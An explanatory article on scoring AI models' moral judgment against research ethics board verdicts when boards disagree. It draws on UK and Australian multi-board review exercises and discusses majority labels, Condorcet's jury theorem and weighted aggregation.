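# Scoring AI moral judgment when ethics boards disagree

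## Ethics boards, their verdicts and how a verdict becomes a test label

An ethics board is a committee that decides whether a study on people may go ahead. A clinical ethics consultant is a person or small team in a hospital who advises on a moral question in one patient's care. Both make expert judgments on hard cases as part of their ordinary work, and these could serve as an answer key for testing the moral judgment of AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots. A tester gives the model a case that a board has already decided and compares the two answers. But two boards often decide the same case differently, so a model's score can depend on which board supplied the answer.

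### What boards and consultants do

An ethics board is usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, a research ethics committee (REC) in the United Kingdom and a human research ethics committee (HREC) in Australia. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since 28 April 2026, sets out the British rules. Under that policy, a board considers whether a study's expected benefits, to participants or to other people, outweigh the risks and inconveniences. It also examines how the researchers will obtain informed consent and protect participants. A study that needs review cannot start without the board's favourable opinion.

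Board members in the UK are unpaid volunteers. Some are doctors, nurses or researchers, and others are lay members with no professional involvement in research. A quorum is five members, including the chair and at least one lay member. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes English boards of up to eighteen people who met once a month and reviewed about six studies in four hours, at about 45 minutes each.

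Most of what a board knows about a study comes from the application form, the study plan, and the information sheets and consent forms for participants. Members work through these with a list of prompts. The *Ethics review form* of the Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs the boards in England, includes prompts on whether the researchers choose participants fairly and whether people who struggle with English could take part. The board assumes that the paperwork is true and that others have checked the quality of the science. The research team can usually answer questions at the meeting, so a verdict may depend on something said there that appears in no document a model could read.

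Clinical ethics consultants advise on the care of individual patients rather than on study plans. For example, a family may want to continue life support that the medical team considers futile, or a patient may refuse an operation while the staff doubt that the patient understands the refusal. The consultant typically reads the medical record, talks to the people involved and recommends a course of action, which the treating clinicians can usually decline. The recommendation is given in prose rather than chosen from a fixed list of outcomes.

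Advice of that kind is hard to score. In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) set up a research version of such a consultation, in which two trained ethicists separately reviewed the same proposal to collect social media videos about children and beauty products. One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, with three in common. Hey and colleagues concede that no fully objective standard exists for a good ethics review. Boards look like the easier source of labels mainly because their reviews end with a formal outcome.

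### The verdicts, and how much "revise" covers

Since April 2026 a British board has had four possible outcomes at first review, which the HRA's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* lists for studies that do not test a medicine:

- a favourable opinion
- a favourable opinion subject to conditions
- a provisional opinion, with a request for further information
- an unfavourable opinion

For testing purposes these reduce to three verdicts: approve, ask for revisions (the provisional opinion) and reject.

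The most common verdict by far is a request for revisions. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) reports the outcomes of applications that went to a full board meeting in 2015. Boards gave 71% of them a provisional opinion, 19% a favourable opinion with conditions, 5% a favourable opinion without conditions and 5% an unfavourable opinion. Almost every provisional opinion (99.9%) became favourable once the researchers had revised their application. These figures are old, but *Review outcomes*, the University of St Andrews' guide for its researchers, also describes a provisional or conditional opinion as the common first result.

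A program that answered "revise" to every application would have matched 71% of the first verdicts in 2015. That score depends on how the test builder labels conditional approvals. In 2015 they let a study proceed without a second review, which is a reason to count them as approvals. But the 2026 policy document describes the conditional opinion as the one a board gives when it needs further information. If the test builder also labeled the 2015 conditional approvals "revise", the same program would score 90%.

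"Revise" also covers largely unrelated concerns. Dixon-Woods and colleagues sorted boards' concerns into problems with documents, problems with the study's design and ethical problems such as safety, confidentiality and consent. They cite an earlier finding that 87% of applications not approved at first review had defects such as missing information, breaches of procedure, contradictions within the form, or spelling and grammar mistakes. Guidance for board members in England and Wales, *Request for Further Information (RFI) and Ethics Review Form (ERF) recommendations* (2025), includes model requests. In one, the board asks whether clinics outside the National Health Service could keep participants overnight if necessary, and how the researchers would support them if not. In another, it asks for a calendar in the information sheet so that participants can see how much time the study will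 take. Both requests could lead to the same verdict, although the first concerns participants' safety and the second concerns the clarity of a leaflet.

### From verdict to label

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest kind, each case is stored with an answer, called its label, and the score is the share of cases on which the model's answer matches the label. The source of the labels, whether a group of people or a rulebook, is the reference standard. The score measures agreement with that standard, so it is only as good a measure of moral judgment as the standard itself.

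Building test cases takes a good deal of judgment. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a benchmark of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each case describes a patient and offers two mutually exclusive recommendations. In one case, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. A language model drafted 110 candidate cases, and physicians rejected 60 and edited nearly half of the rest. Each tested model answered every case ten times in ordinary prose, and a second model identified which option it had chosen. Twenty-five physicians answered the same cases independently. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Chandak and colleagues compared the models with the whole panel rather than declaring one option correct. They could not have done this if they had stored only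 a single label for each case.

Some tests use no reference standard. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* put 60 dilemmas to five main models, three times each, and measured how often each model's answers matched across repeats and how often they matched the other models' answers. This design can show that two models give different advice, but not which advice is better.

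Earlier projects mostly collected moral judgments from members of the public. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), in its survey of the field, mentions Delphi, a model trained on the judgments of crowd workers, who are paid small sums to complete short tasks online. The ETHICS benchmark scores models on their agreement with human raters. In *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, Sam and Vavekanand (2024) objected that the benchmark's labels came from students, and that human raters in general often disagree and may not represent the wider population. They instead used dilemmas that existing rules settle, such as deciding the order in which to treat casualties after a disaster.

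Other benchmark builders have moved towards professional authority. *TenetBench* (2026) uses professional codes of ethics as its reference standard. For *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), three subject experts and one ethics expert reviewed the answer keys. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), the clinician and the bioethicist who criticised the draft cases were simulated, but the researchers plan to have clinical ethicists judge the same cases as the models. They have begun working with hospital ethics committees to arrange this.

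An ethics board has several advantages over a crowd of online workers. Its members complete required training and hear one another's objections before they decide. UK boards publish a summary of every study they review, along with the outcome of the review, and a researcher who receives an unfavourable opinion can appeal. A board's verdict also has consequences, whereas a crowd worker's answer to an invented dilemma usually affects nobody. A refusal stops a study, and an approval exposes real people to whatever risk the study carries.

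Those advantages make a verdict more considered, but it is still not a purely moral judgment, because the board is deciding whether a particular study may begin under particular rules. UK policy puts the law ahead of ethical judgment and forbids a board to approve research that it believes would be illegal. A board may therefore reject a study for legal reasons. It may also request revisions because a leaflet is badly written.

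### One application, three boards

An invented application shows what happens when boards differ. A university team wants to study the moods of 300 pupils aged 14 to 17. Every evening for eight weeks, a phone app asks them how they feel and whether they have thought of harming themselves. A pupil who reports such thoughts immediately sees a crisis line number, and a psychologist reads the answers on the next working day. Parents receive a letter and can withdraw their child, and the team treats no reply as consent. Pupils who finish receive a £40 voucher each.

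Board A approves the study because its members think the questions do little harm and the crisis number is more help than these pupils would otherwise get. Board B asks for revisions because the information sheet does not tell families that nobody reads the answers overnight. Board C rejects the study, arguing that a parent's silence is not consent and that a weekend could pass before an adult responds to a child in danger.

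A model given the same application outputs "ask for revisions", with the explanation that £40 might pressure pupils to stay in a study they want to leave.

| Source of the label | Stored label | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Board A | Approve | Fail |
| Board B | Ask for revisions | Pass |
| Board C | Reject | Fail |

The model's answer is the same in every row. On a benchmark full of such cases, Board A's labels would rank a permissive model first, while Board C's would rank a strict one first. Even the pass is doubtful, because the model missed the problem that Board B wanted fixed and objected to something that Board B accepted.

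There are five main proposals for scoring a model in this situation:

1. Use the verdict that most boards gave as the label, which would require more boards in this example because the first three are tied.
2. Compare the spread of the model's answers over many runs with the verdict distribution, meaning the share of boards that gave each verdict (here a third each).
3. Score only convergent cases, those on which the share of boards giving the same verdict passes a stated threshold, and drop applications like this one.
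4. Score the reasons, so that a model earns credit for noticing the unread answers or the silent parents and little for arriving at the same verdict as Board B by another route.
5. Score self-consistency, by checking whether the model returns the same verdict when the same application comes back, repeated or reworded.

Testing these proposals directly would require a set of applications, with full paperwork, that many boards had each reviewed and a set of models had answered. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public benchmark that scores models on several boards' verdicts about the same case. Routine review in the UK does not produce this data, because policy sends each application to at most one board unless the law or an appeal requires another. The paperwork is also confidential. *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system built for ethics review,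 names strict privacy limits on real review files as an obstacle and notes that the field lacks standardised benchmarks.

The evidence therefore has to come from two separate sources. Regulators and researchers have occasionally sent one application to many boards and recorded the split verdicts, as in the English exercises that Trace and Kolstoe analysed and the Australian one in *Same Data, Different Decisions*, from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC). None of these exercises tested a model. The experiments that do test models take their human judgments from physicians, ethicists or the public. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, for example, physicians agreed with each other on 55.9% of ethics questions, but each of them answered alone. A board's members discuss an application before returning a single verdict,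 so a figure for individual physicians is at best a rough guide to how often two boards would agree.

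## What happens when many boards review the same case

### The exercises

The HRA has regularly checked how far its boards agree by sending the same application to a group of them, in exercises it calls Shared Ethical Debates. It uses a real application that has already been through ethics review, with the researchers' permission. Each board discusses the application at an ordinary meeting and sends its minutes to a coordinator.

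Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of two such exercises. In one, 15 boards considered a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine asked for revisions and six rejected it. In the other, 20 boards considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who sleep beside a parent. Fifteen asked for revisions and five rejected it. No board approved either study. The difference between asking for revisions and rejecting a study was sometimes small. Some boards had similar discussions but reached different verdicts, and Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason for this in the minutes.

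These boards' members knew they were taking part in an exercise. Some boards seemed to overcompensate by raising a great many points, while others raised surprisingly few.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided this problem by presenting their exercise as an ordinary application. They were planning WHEAT, a trial comparing two common ways of caring for premature babies during a blood transfusion: stopping milk feeds or continuing them. Babies would join the trial unless their parents opted out. The HRA asked 88 boards whether they would take part in an exercise of this kind, and 27 agreed. The researchers used 12 of these boards, whose members did not know which application was the exercise. One board rejected the trial outright and eleven asked for a written response. After reading the responses, nine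 approved the trial and two rejected it. All three rejections were over the opt-out consent.

An Australian exercise in 2025 used two versions of an invented application. *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks* (Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein, 2025) reports the results for CT:IQ, a clinical trials organisation that ran the project with the ARDC. The invented researchers wanted data from an earlier trial on very premature babies to study the parents' quality of life. In one version, the parents had given broad consent, meaning they had agreed in advance to future research with their data. In the other, the original consent form did not mention future research, and the researchers asked the board to waive the need for consent. With broad consent, two boards approved, two asked for revisions and two rejected. Without it, ten asked for revisions, two rejected and none approved.

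The sample is too weak to support the apparent finding that broad consent divided the boards. Warren and colleagues invited 188 boards. Thirty-four volunteered, 17 for each version, but 16 of those dropped out, most of them citing workload and staffing or giving no reason. Eleven of the dropouts had the broad-consent version, which left six boards in that group and twelve in the other. The eleven missing verdicts could easily have turned an even split into a clear majority. The boards also knew that this was a benchmarking exercise, and some appeared to treat it as a test of how many problems they could find.

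In a follow-up survey, all of the Australian boards expressed some confidence that other boards would decide as they had. The boards that approved tended to be the most confident, although only two of the 18 had approved. A board's confidence in its verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether a second board would agree.

Each of these exercises covers one study, but Angell, Sutton and colleagues, in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, followed 18 real applications through the three boards of one English health region in 2004 and 2005. One board took the lead on each application, and the applicant saw only that board's decision letter. The other two boards received it among their ordinary papers, unmarked as a duplicate, though members may sometimes have guessed. All three boards gave the same verdict on 11 applications, two of the three agreed on six, and all three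 differed on one.

### The verdict counts

| Exercise | Boards | Approve | Revise | Reject | Between-board agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine (Trace and Kolstoe) | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 49% |
| Infant sleep boxes (Trace and Kolstoe) | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 61% |
| WHEAT, first response (Gale and colleagues' count) | 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 83% |
| WHEAT, first response (Trace and Kolstoe's count) | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 68% |
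| WHEAT, final verdict | 12 | 9 | n/a | 3 | 59% |
| Australian data request, broad consent (Warren and colleagues) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Australian data request, no broad consent (Warren and colleagues) | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 70% |
| 18 applications (Angell and colleagues) | 3 each | 1 | 42 | 9 | 72% |

The last row adds up to 52 verdicts rather than 54 because one board twice ruled that an application fell outside its remit. A benchmark with three possible answers has no way to record that outcome.

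The last column gives between-board agreement, which is the chance that two boards picked at random from the group gave the same verdict. It is calculated here from the counts. In the herbal medicine exercise, for example, 15 boards make 105 pairs. Both boards asked for revisions in 36 pairs and rejected the trial in 15, so 51 of the 105 pairs agree, or 49%.

Part of this agreement comes simply from the popularity of "revise". Angell and colleagues corrected for this with a statistic called kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the boards achieved:

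κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Angell and colleagues grouped the single approval with the requests for revisions, which raised observed agreement to 75.9%. Boards that gave verdicts at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed 66.3% of the time, so kappa is about 0.096 / 0.337, or 0.29. They report 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. That range includes both agreement no better than chance and fairly strong agreement, so 18 applications are too few to establish how consistent the three boards were.

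The other counts are just as imprecise. If the 15 boards in the herbal medicine exercise were a random sample, the true share of boards that would ask for revisions could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

Most of the cases were also unusually hard. Trace and Kolstoe describe the herbal medicine trial as particularly contentious. Warren and colleagues wrote their application around known areas of complexity, and Gale and colleagues included four features they wanted to test, one of which was the opt-out consent. Boards probably agree more often on routine applications. The best evidence comes from Angell and colleagues, who chose applications to cover different types of research and applicant and found that boards were unanimous on most of them.

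An older American experiment does not fit in the table. In 1982 Goldman and Katz sent three research plans to 32 university boards, of which 22 took part. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The experimenters knew about these defects beforehand, so they had grounds for calling an approval a mistake, which makes their method attractive for testing a model. Goldman and Katz report in their abstract that the boards consistently withheld approval, but according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, which summarizes research on American boards, a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Both accounts could be true if boards accepted the science but withheld approval because of the consent form. A benchmark builder would need the individual verdicts to find out.

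### First response or final verdict

Of these exercises, only WHEAT followed each board from its first response to a final verdict. The first responses and the final verdicts give very different labels for scoring a model. By Gale and colleagues' count, a model that answered "approve" would match none of the twelve boards at the first stage and nine at the end. One that answered "revise" would match eleven at the first stage and none at the end, when revision was no longer an option.

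Even the first-stage counts differ. Gale and colleagues list no immediate approvals. Trace and Kolstoe, who analysed the same boards' minutes, list one immediate approval and ten requests for a response, but later in their article they mention three immediate approvals. One team may have counted a conditional approval as an approval, and the other as a request for revisions.

Labeling only the boards' first responses also hides how far apart they were. On the four features that Gale and colleagues were testing, one board asked the researchers only to delete a sentence about the benefits of taking part. A second wrote that opt-out consent did not seem ethical and that the researchers should replace it with opt-in consent, and a third also told them to switch to opt-in. All three responses would be labeled "revise". After the researchers responded, the first board approved the trial, the second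 accepted opt-out consent because of further data, and the third rejected the trial.

These boards differed in their final verdicts, but those verdicts were on a revised version of the researchers' application. Eleven boards asked for changes to the documents, typically to two of them. The researchers also sent written replies with a median length of 941 words; the longest was 5,227. A tester who gives a model only the original paperwork and scores its answer against the final verdict is asking for a judgment that no board made. A fair test against final verdicts would also have to include the amended documents and the correspondence.

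The Shared Ethical Debates covered only the first stage of review, because the boards could not question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe think the verdicts would probably have been different if the boards had been able to do so. They cite an earlier study in which researchers who attended the board's meeting were more likely to be asked for revisions instead of being rejected. Some of the eleven rejections in the two English exercises might therefore have been requests for revisions in a real review.

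Dialogue does not remove all disagreement, however. Of the three boards that rejected WHEAT, two had met the researchers in person and the third had spoken to them by telephone.

For some tests, the lack of dialogue is an advantage. A model that reads the paperwork once and answers is in much the same position as a board in a Shared Ethical Debate, so comparing the two is reasonably fair. The comparison is less useful for judging whether the study should have gone ahead, because talking with the researchers might have resolved the board's concerns.

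### Clinical ethics consultants

The closest equivalent for clinical ethics consultants is a survey published in 1993, which presented seven versions of one case to people attending an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation. The sample was 154 people and the response rate was 77%. Of the respondents, 62% were ethics consultants and 81% sat on ethics committees.

The patient in the case was in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness. The versions differed in what the family wanted and in what the patient had written in an advance directive, a document setting out a person's wishes about future treatment. Respondents broadly agreed on only one version, in which the directive and the family both favoured stopping life-prolonging treatment. In that version, 93% recommended stopping all of it. Recommendations on the other six versions varied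 considerably, and no respondent followed the patient's directive in every version. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up study.

One clear strength of the 1993 survey as a source of labels is that many experts answered the same set of related cases, so a tester could check whether a model's advice changes where the experts' advice changed. But the respondents filled in a form without reading a medical record or talking to the family, and meeting the patient's relatives might have changed their advice. The answers are also more than thirty years old, and professional opinion may have changed since.

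More recently, Turner, Brummett and Salter found in *On what grounds?* that there was little overlap in the references American consultants and educators used, even on the same topic. They leave open whether the consultants would also give different recommendations.

Hospital archives contain real consultations, but each consultation has advice from only one source. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* covers 243 consultations at one German university hospital between 2008 and 2019. Some ended without a recommendation because the consultants had helped the people involved reach their own decision, so those cases would have no label for scoring an AI.

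### Many cases with one board, few cases with many

The table of verdicts covers 23 cases, counting the two Australian versions separately. Eighteen had only three boards each. Four of the five cases with more boards concern newborn babies or their parents. A model's score on those five would be weak evidence of how it judges a cancer trial or a study of prisoners.

Ordinary archives are far larger, but they hold only one verdict per application, so a reader can't tell whether a board was strict or the application was weak. The 24 English boards that Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied received 1,442 applications in two seven-month periods in 2012 and 2013. In the 2012 period, six of the boards approved 33% of their applications and the other 18 approved 29%. The six may have been slightly more lenient or received slightly better applications.

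Boards can differ a great deal in how often they modify the studies they review. The National Academies summarise a survey of American boards in the mid-1970s in which 14% of boards had modified every study they reviewed, while 22% had modified no more than a third. An archive from a board in the first group would contain no studies that passed unchanged. A single board's records can also make questions look more settled than they are. At one American hospital in the 1980s, the board's members were unanimous in 97% of cases, but that figure only measures agreement among colleagues in the same room.

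The 18 applications that Angell and colleagues followed show how this could affect a benchmark. Suppose a tester had only one of the three boards' records and used that board's verdicts as labels. The table below shows how many of the 18 labels would have been matched by each of the other two boards and by the program that always answers "revise".

| Answers from | Board 1's labels | Board 2's labels | Board 3's labels |
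|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | n/a | 15 | 12 |
| Board 2 | 15 | n/a | 12 |
| Board 3 | 12 | 12 | n/a |
| Program that always answers "revise" | 16 | 14 | 12 |

The program beats both real boards on Board 1's labels and ties with them on Board 3's. If a model scored 16 out of 18 on Board 1's archive, the tester could not tell from the score alone whether it was an excellent judge of research ethics or something like this program.

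Trials run at several hospitals used to produce records of many boards reviewing the same case, without anyone having to set up an exercise for the purpose. Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, compared 16 American boards that had reviewed the same plan for a trial of ventilator settings. All 16 belonged to institutions that took part in the trial, so the sample excluded any board whose refusal had kept its hospital out. It is therefore better suited to comparing the conditions boards set than to counting approvals and rejections. Such records are also becoming rarer, because US rules now generally require a single board to review a multisite study for all the sites.

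A tester could start now with WHEAT and the Australian exercise, since the researchers published the application documents for both. Gale and colleagues also published the boards' comments and their own replies, so a tester could evaluate a model at either stage. Because all of this is public, the verdicts may already be in a model's training data.

New records would take a lot of volunteers' time. A benchmark of 100 applications, each reviewed by 15 boards, would need 1,500 reviews. Trace and Kolstoe describe boards that review about six studies at each monthly meeting. At that rate, the benchmark would fill 250 meetings, which would occupy all 67 boards that England had in 2017 for nearly four months if they reviewed nothing else.

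## Scoring against the majority verdict

The simplest of the five proposals is to use the majority verdict as the label. For the herbal medicine trial, the label would be "revise", by nine boards to six. A model that answered "reject" would fail the case, even though six boards gave the same answer.

### Why keep only one label

Boards also reduce their members' views to a single decision. Members may disagree, but the researchers receive one outcome, because a study either goes ahead or does not. Similarly, a hospital cannot partly withdraw life support to reflect a split among its consultants. A model that advises such institutions would also have to give a single answer, so it is reasonable to test whether it picks the one most experts would pick. The score is also easy to read. A model that matches 80 labels out of 100 ranks above one that matches 70. In *The "Problem" of Human Label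 Variation*, Plank (2022) criticises merging people's answers into one label but acknowledges that it is still the most common way to handle disagreement.

However, the need to decide does not show that the majority is right. An institution needs one verdict to act on, and it gets one by authorizing a particular board to decide. A tester with 15 verdicts on file does not have to act on any of them. To treat the majority verdict as correct, the tester needs a reason to think that majorities are more accurate than single boards.

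The usual reason for scoring against the majority verdict is that pooling cancels individual error. One board may overlook a risk that most others notice, and another may be unusually strict about leaflets. There is some evidence for this from medical ethics. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models each answer ethical questions and grade the other nine models' answers. The averaged marks tracked human grading substantially better than a single model's marks did. However, averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share.

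### Condorcet's theorem and a 60/40 split

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when pooling improves accuracy. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Every judge has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and p is above one half. The judges are also independent, so learning that one of them was right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, and its chance of being correct approaches 100%. For n judges, that chance is:

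P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If five boards are each right 60% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to a 68% chance that the majority is right. With 15 boards, that chance is 79%.

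Adding two boards to a panel can change the result only when the existing majority leads by one vote. If each board is right 60% of the time, the new boards correct a wrong majority three times for every two times they overturn a right one, so each added pair makes the panel slightly more accurate. If each board were right only 40% of the time, adding boards would make the panel less accurate, and the majority verdict of 15 boards would be right just 21% of the time.

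The same figures measure how stable a majority label is, whether or not any board is right. Suppose 60% of all boards would ask for revisions to an application and 40% would reject it, the same split as in the herbal medicine exercise. The table shows what would happen if a tester recruited boards at random from a large pool.

| Boards recruited | Chance that the majority says "revise" | Chance that two separate panels produce the same label |
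|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | 79% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

Two testers who each recruited five boards would label 43% of such cases differently. On a benchmark of only these cases, a model that always gave the verdict most boards favour would score only about 68% against one tester's labels. Real panels may be less representative than these figures assume, since boards volunteer for the exercises. Nine out of 15 is also a rough estimate of how all boards would divide.

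### When boards make the same mistake

A stable majority can still be wrong if many boards make the same mistake. Even boards that never discuss a case with one another can make correlated errors if something influences several of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methodology among the usual causes. Ethics boards share all three. They read the same application, and in England they follow one national policy and work through the same list of prompts.

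Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, modeled jurors who all interpret the same body of evidence. Sometimes that evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Extra jurors can outvote those who misread the evidence, but the majority will still tend to be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The chance of a correct majority therefore levels off at the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

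Suppose one application in ten is misleading, perhaps because the researchers overstated how quickly a psychologist would respond to a pupil in danger. If each board interprets the paperwork correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 15 boards is right about 73% of the time, compared with 79% if every application were accurate. Adding more boards could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

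Whether shared rules and training make boards more accurate depends on what "correct" means. If the correct verdict is the one national policy requires, training boards in that policy makes them more accurate. But if it is the morally right verdict, a fault in the policy can mislead every board that follows it.

It is also unclear whether boards are right more than half the time on the cases that matter most here. People who usually judge well can be mostly wrong about one confusing kind of case, and several of the exercises used applications that the organisers knew were difficult.

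The theorem also requires that a correct answer exist, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standards that a society has constructed for itself would be enough, provided they existed before the vote, so the theorem does not require moral truths that hold in every society. But a tester cannot define the correct verdict as whatever most boards decide, because the majority would then be right by definition and the theorem would add nothing. Someone who thinks revision and rejection were both defensible responses to the herbal medicine trial has to give up the accuracy argument for that case, although the stability figures would still apply.

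### Giving some boards more weight

A plain majority counts a careless board as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied it to patient records, where different observers may record different answers for the same patient. For ethics boards, it would work like this:

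1. Guess the correct verdict on each application, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each board's verdicts with these guesses to estimate how often it makes each kind of error.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each verdict is for each application.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model behind this procedure. It implies the following rule for step 3:

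P(correct verdict is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is the share of all applications for which k is correct, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the chance that board 1 would return its verdict, y₁, if k were correct.

An invented example shows how the rule can overturn a majority. Suppose that 80% of applications need revisions and 20% deserve rejection. Boards A and B are strict: each rejects 80% of the applications that deserve rejection, but also 40% of those that need revisions. Board C asks for revisions on 90% of the applications that need them and on 30% of those that deserve rejection. If A and B reject an application and C asks for revisions, the weight for "revise" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.115, and the weight for "reject" is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.038. "Revise" therefore has a 75% chance of being correct, even though two of the three boards chose "reject".

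This can work well when the items have right answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that, in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when the simulated group had no adversarial annotators. A simpler method that gave each annotator a single reliability score did no better than majority voting when each item had only three votes.

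The method is a problem for ethics boards because it infers reliability from agreement with other judges, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". If a few boards consistently rejected opt-out consent while the rest accepted it, the method would treat their position as error and give them less weight, even if they had the better argument. Specialists can also make the method do worse than majority voting. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item in which the method gives most of the weight to workers who are expert in only one type and then mislabels the other.

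The existing records are also too small. The larger exercises gave each board a single application, which provides almost no evidence of its usual errors. Angell and colleagues' 18 applications are more useful, but a tester would have to estimate 20 quantities from 52 verdicts, only one of which was an approval. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak assumption that each judge picks the right category 60% of the time. With so few verdicts, the results would depend heavily on that assumption.

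### Benchmarks with a single expert key

Some medical-ethics benchmarks take their answers from written codes or regulations instead of a majority vote. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) has 1,568 multiple-choice and 7,056 open questions based on the ethical codes of Australian psychologists and psychiatrists. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) derives 986 questions from Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics.

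*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from textbooks and a journal. It is named after principlism, which analyses medical cases using four principles: respecting patients' choices, avoiding harm, doing good and treating people fairly. Its 2,182 multiple-choice questions come from 350 medical ethics textbooks. Language models selected suitable passages and turned them into questions, each with one correct option. Two experts reviewed each of about 2,500 drafts, which led to 393 revisions and 318 deletions.

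The other 1,466 questions are open-ended and use cases from the American Medical Association's *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Language models extracted key points from the journal's expert commentaries, and at least two reviewers checked each point. A tested model earns full, half or no credit for each point, so the answer key for this part of the benchmark is a list of considerations instead of a verdict.

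The reviewers were four practising physicians and eight medical postgraduates. For the multiple-choice questions, their screen showed the stored answer and an explanation, and it is easier to agree on a proposed answer than on one each person has to find alone. Hong and colleagues' account of how they filtered the questions is also puzzling. They report removing questions that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly, yet every tested model, including those two, answered 558 of the remaining questions correctly.

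Of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, o3 had the highest overall score, with 74.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7 out of 100 on the open ones. Most models scored higher on the multiple-choice questions; GPT-4.1, for example, scored 74.7% on those and 70.8 on the open ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that models know ethical principles better than they apply them. They may be right, but the gap between the two scores is weak evidence for this because a percentage of correct options and a percentage of rubric points are not on the same scale.

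Three clinical experts marked 480 of the open answers, and their marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement. The automated grader's marks had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' average. The higher figure does not show that it grades better than an expert, because the average of three people's marks is less erratic than one person's marks.

A single answer key is reasonable for many of the textbook questions. One asks how to make decisions for a patient with diminished autonomy. The correct option is to make sure the patient's proxy can make informed and uncoerced decisions, and one wrong option has the provider decide without consulting the family. Few ethicists would hesitate over that choice. Plank accepts a single label where people largely agree, as they do about whether a picture contains a bird. That reasoning does not extend to the applications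 on which ethics boards disagree.

### Two failures on the boards' own records

The broad-consent version of the Australian data request split the boards 2-2-2, so no verdict had a majority. Four of the six boards would have disagreed with whichever label the tester chose.

In each of the other four cases with more than three boards, the majority verdict at first review is "revise". A program that always answers "revise" would get a perfect score on these cases without reading the applications, but it would match only 45 of the 59 individual board verdicts, or 76%. Storing only the majority as the label leaves out the 14 verdicts that differed and makes the program look better than it is. The program would also do well on Angell and colleagues' 18 applications. Seventeen had a majority verdict, and the published counts allow at most three of those to be rejections, so the program would match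 at least 14.

Using final verdicts would mostly change which constant answer scores highest; on WHEAT it would be "approve". A tester could expose programs that always give the same answer by calculating the score separately for each of the three labels and averaging the results, because any constant answer would then score one third. But this requires cases in which most boards approved or rejected the study at first review, and the larger exercises contain none.

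### Repairs to the majority rule

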